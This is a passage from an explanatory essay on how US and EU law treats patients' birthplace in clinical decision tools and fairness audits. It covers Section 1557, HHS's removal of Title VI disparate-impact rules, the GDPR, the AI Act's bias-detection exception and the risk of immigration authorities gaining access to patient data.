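Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Its implementing regulation, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), defines national origin to include the place of origin of a person or their ancestors, "such as country or world region". This covers both birthplace and migrant background, so Huskic wouldn't have had to prove anything about his ethnicity. The definition also includes the linguistic characteristics of a national origin group, so it may cover a model that uses preferred language or the need for an interpreter.

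The regulation has a section on "patient care decision support tools", which means anything automated or non-automated that a provider uses to support clinical decisions. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists formulas, calculators and risk-assessment tools among the examples given by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A paper questionnaire counts as much as a neural network. The section has three parts:

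1. Providers must not discriminate through the use of these tools.
2. They must make reasonable, continuing efforts to find out which of their tools use input variables that measure race, national origin or another protected characteristic.
3. For each tool they find, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The second and third duties took effect in May 2025 and apply to the hospital or insurer that uses a tool. A software company that gets no federal money has no duties under this section, although it may be the only one that knows what is in the model.

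The regulation neither forbids birthplace as a predictor nor defines "reasonable efforts". A hospital whose tuberculosis form asks where the patient was born could record the evidence for the question, check calibration by birthplace and make sure the answer leads only to an offer of a test. It should probably be more careful with a score that ranks patients for scarce places.

The duty to search covers only tools that use protected variables as inputs, so it can miss tools that produce biased results without them. The commercial program that ranked Black patients too low because it predicted costs did not use race. A hospital could review its tools, find no protected variable in that program and have no further duty under the second and third parts. The general ban would still apply, but someone would first have to discover the problem.

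### The American rules at the end of 2026

Section 1557's rules on decision tools still apply after two changes, though the second may have weakened them. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the regulation that defined sex discrimination to include gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

The second change concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Until July 2026, HHS's Title VI regulations also banned practices with discriminatory effects, whatever their purpose ("disparate impact"). On 23 July, HHS announced that it was ending that ban. It argued that the old rules went beyond the law and encouraged organisations to make decisions based on race to avoid trouble with regulators.

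LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that HHS issued the rule without public comment and with immediate effect. Private individuals had been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so enforcement had depended on the government. The advocacy group NHeLP warned that a similar Department of Justice rule would make discriminatory effects in health care harder to identify and remedy.

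LeadingAge stresses that the change is limited to Title VI, and the change left the section on decision tools in place. But the two sets of rules are connected, because the Code of Federal Regulations requires health providers to follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI rules, which no longer mention effects. Under the Code, however, these prohibitions don't limit Section 1557's general ban on discrimination. A lawyer could therefore argue either way about a model that uses no protected variable but misses many more cases among migrants. The current administration seems unlikely to bring such a case.

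Statistical disparities still have some legal weight, because HHS will consider them alongside other evidence of intentional discrimination. An internal audit that found twice as many missed cases among migrants could count against a hospital that then did nothing. That is a good reason to act on audits, but a cautious legal department might decide not to run them. Runquist, who advised hospitals in November 2026 to make disparities visible, also considers how well that advice holds up as federal requirements narrow.

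The new rule could also make it riskier to use birthplace openly. HHS removed a provision that had let organisations give special consideration to national origin to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A hospital that sets a lower threshold for migrants only to even out error rates now has less legal protection. Tuberculosis screening is easier to defend because it is based on a difference in individual risk.

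American and European law therefore give developers different incentives. In the US, leaving birthplace out of a model is legally safer, even if the model's errors fall mainly on migrants. In the EU, asking a single question about birthplace is fairly safe, but a model's unequal effects can still be challenged.

### Using birthplace to audit a model in Europe

An auditor needs patients' birthplaces even when the model doesn't use them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. The listed categories include data about health and data revealing racial or ethnic origin, but not birthplace.

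Whether birthplace "reveals" ethnic origin is uncertain. In the two discrimination cases, the Court held that birthplace alone doesn't establish someone's ethnicity. But it has read the GDPR broadly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, it held that the stricter rules covered the name of an official's partner because publishing it could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. By that reasoning, a birthplace combined with a first language and the parents' birthplaces could well count as revealing ethnic origin.

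Whether birthplace legally counts as ethnic origin matters less for most fairness audits than for a developer who wants to add birthplace to a dataset. An audit already uses health data, so the hospital needs a legal basis for handling special categories of data anyway. For the developer, a narrow reading of ethnic origin is convenient because it makes birthplace easier to use in an audit, though it also makes birthplace harder to use in a discrimination claim.

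The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a separate exception for "high-risk" AI systems, a class that includes many medical devices. Under Article 10(5), providers of these systems (the companies that develop them or put them on the market) could process special categories of data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 10(5) among the provisions the European Commission proposed to amend. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities responded in January 2026 by recommending that the requirement of strict necessity be kept, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards.

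The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (8 July 2026), adds an Article 4a on using sensitive data to detect and correct bias. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the changes entered into force on 27 July and widened the legal basis for this processing, which is still allowed only where strictly necessary. It lists this among the changes that affect organisations using AI as well as those developing it. That would be useful for birthplace, because a hospital knows its patients but the developer may never see where they were born.

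The same law postponed the main obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For now, hospitals and developers have broader permission to look for bias and more time before the Act requires them to do so.

The permission doesn't cover paper questionnaires, which aren't AI systems, and it doesn't help where nobody recorded birthplace. The 2024 version required providers to keep the sensitive data from other parties and to delete the data once they had corrected the bias. These conditions protect patients but make it harder for hospitals to pool their data, which audits of small groups often require.

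One way around this is to take patients' origin from national data, as the researchers in The Hague did. GPs there didn't have to ask patients where they were born or keep the answer.

### Can patients safely say where they were born?

Privacy law protects patients only if the authorities follow it. In July 2026, *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reported on new court filings from a lawsuit in which Democratic-led states are challenging access to Medicaid data by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Officials at Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, had improperly shared data about millions of people with ICE, which then passed it to Palantir, a data analytics company.

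Courts have given patients only partial protection. A federal judge in California issued an injunction limiting the use of Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he later ordered 22 states and the government to agree on the injunction's scope, because he was unsure how it should apply to people with temporary protection under a programme for immigrants who arrived as children. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that a federal judge in New York refused to block an HHS plan to share aid recipients' information with the Department of Homeland Security, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm.

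These cases are about benefit records in general, which differ from a hospital's own record of birthplace. Ordinary insurance claims don't include birthplace, and leaving it off a clinic's form gives limited protection to someone whose name and address the government already has. But including it would make a leaked file more useful for finding immigrants. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 patients, of whom 20,000 were born abroad, and 3,000 of those have no legal right to stay. Those 3,000 make up 3% of the whole file. Searching only the patients born abroad would raise the share to 15% and put 17,000 citizens and legal residents under suspicion.

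An American clinic can promise not to volunteer a patient's country of birth, but it can't promise that a court order or a change of policy will never force it to disclose the information. Some patients will therefore refuse to answer, and they are unlikely to be typical. People without legal status have the most to fear, and many of them may also be recent arrivals, whose tuberculosis risk tends to be highest. If the software treats a blank as "born in the US", the model will underestimate risk for the patients the question was meant to help.

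A clinic can reduce the danger by storing less information. For tuberculosis, a nurse could ask whether the patient has ever lived for more than a month in a country where the disease is common, and record only yes or no. A US-born aid worker would also answer yes, so the entry wouldn't show where anyone was born. The nurse could also order the test without recording the answer. But the clinic would then have to collect birthplaces separately to check whether its models work for patients born abroad. An anonymous survey of birthplaces and diagnoses could show how common a disease is among foreign-born patients, but without a link to their records it couldn't show which of them the model had missed.
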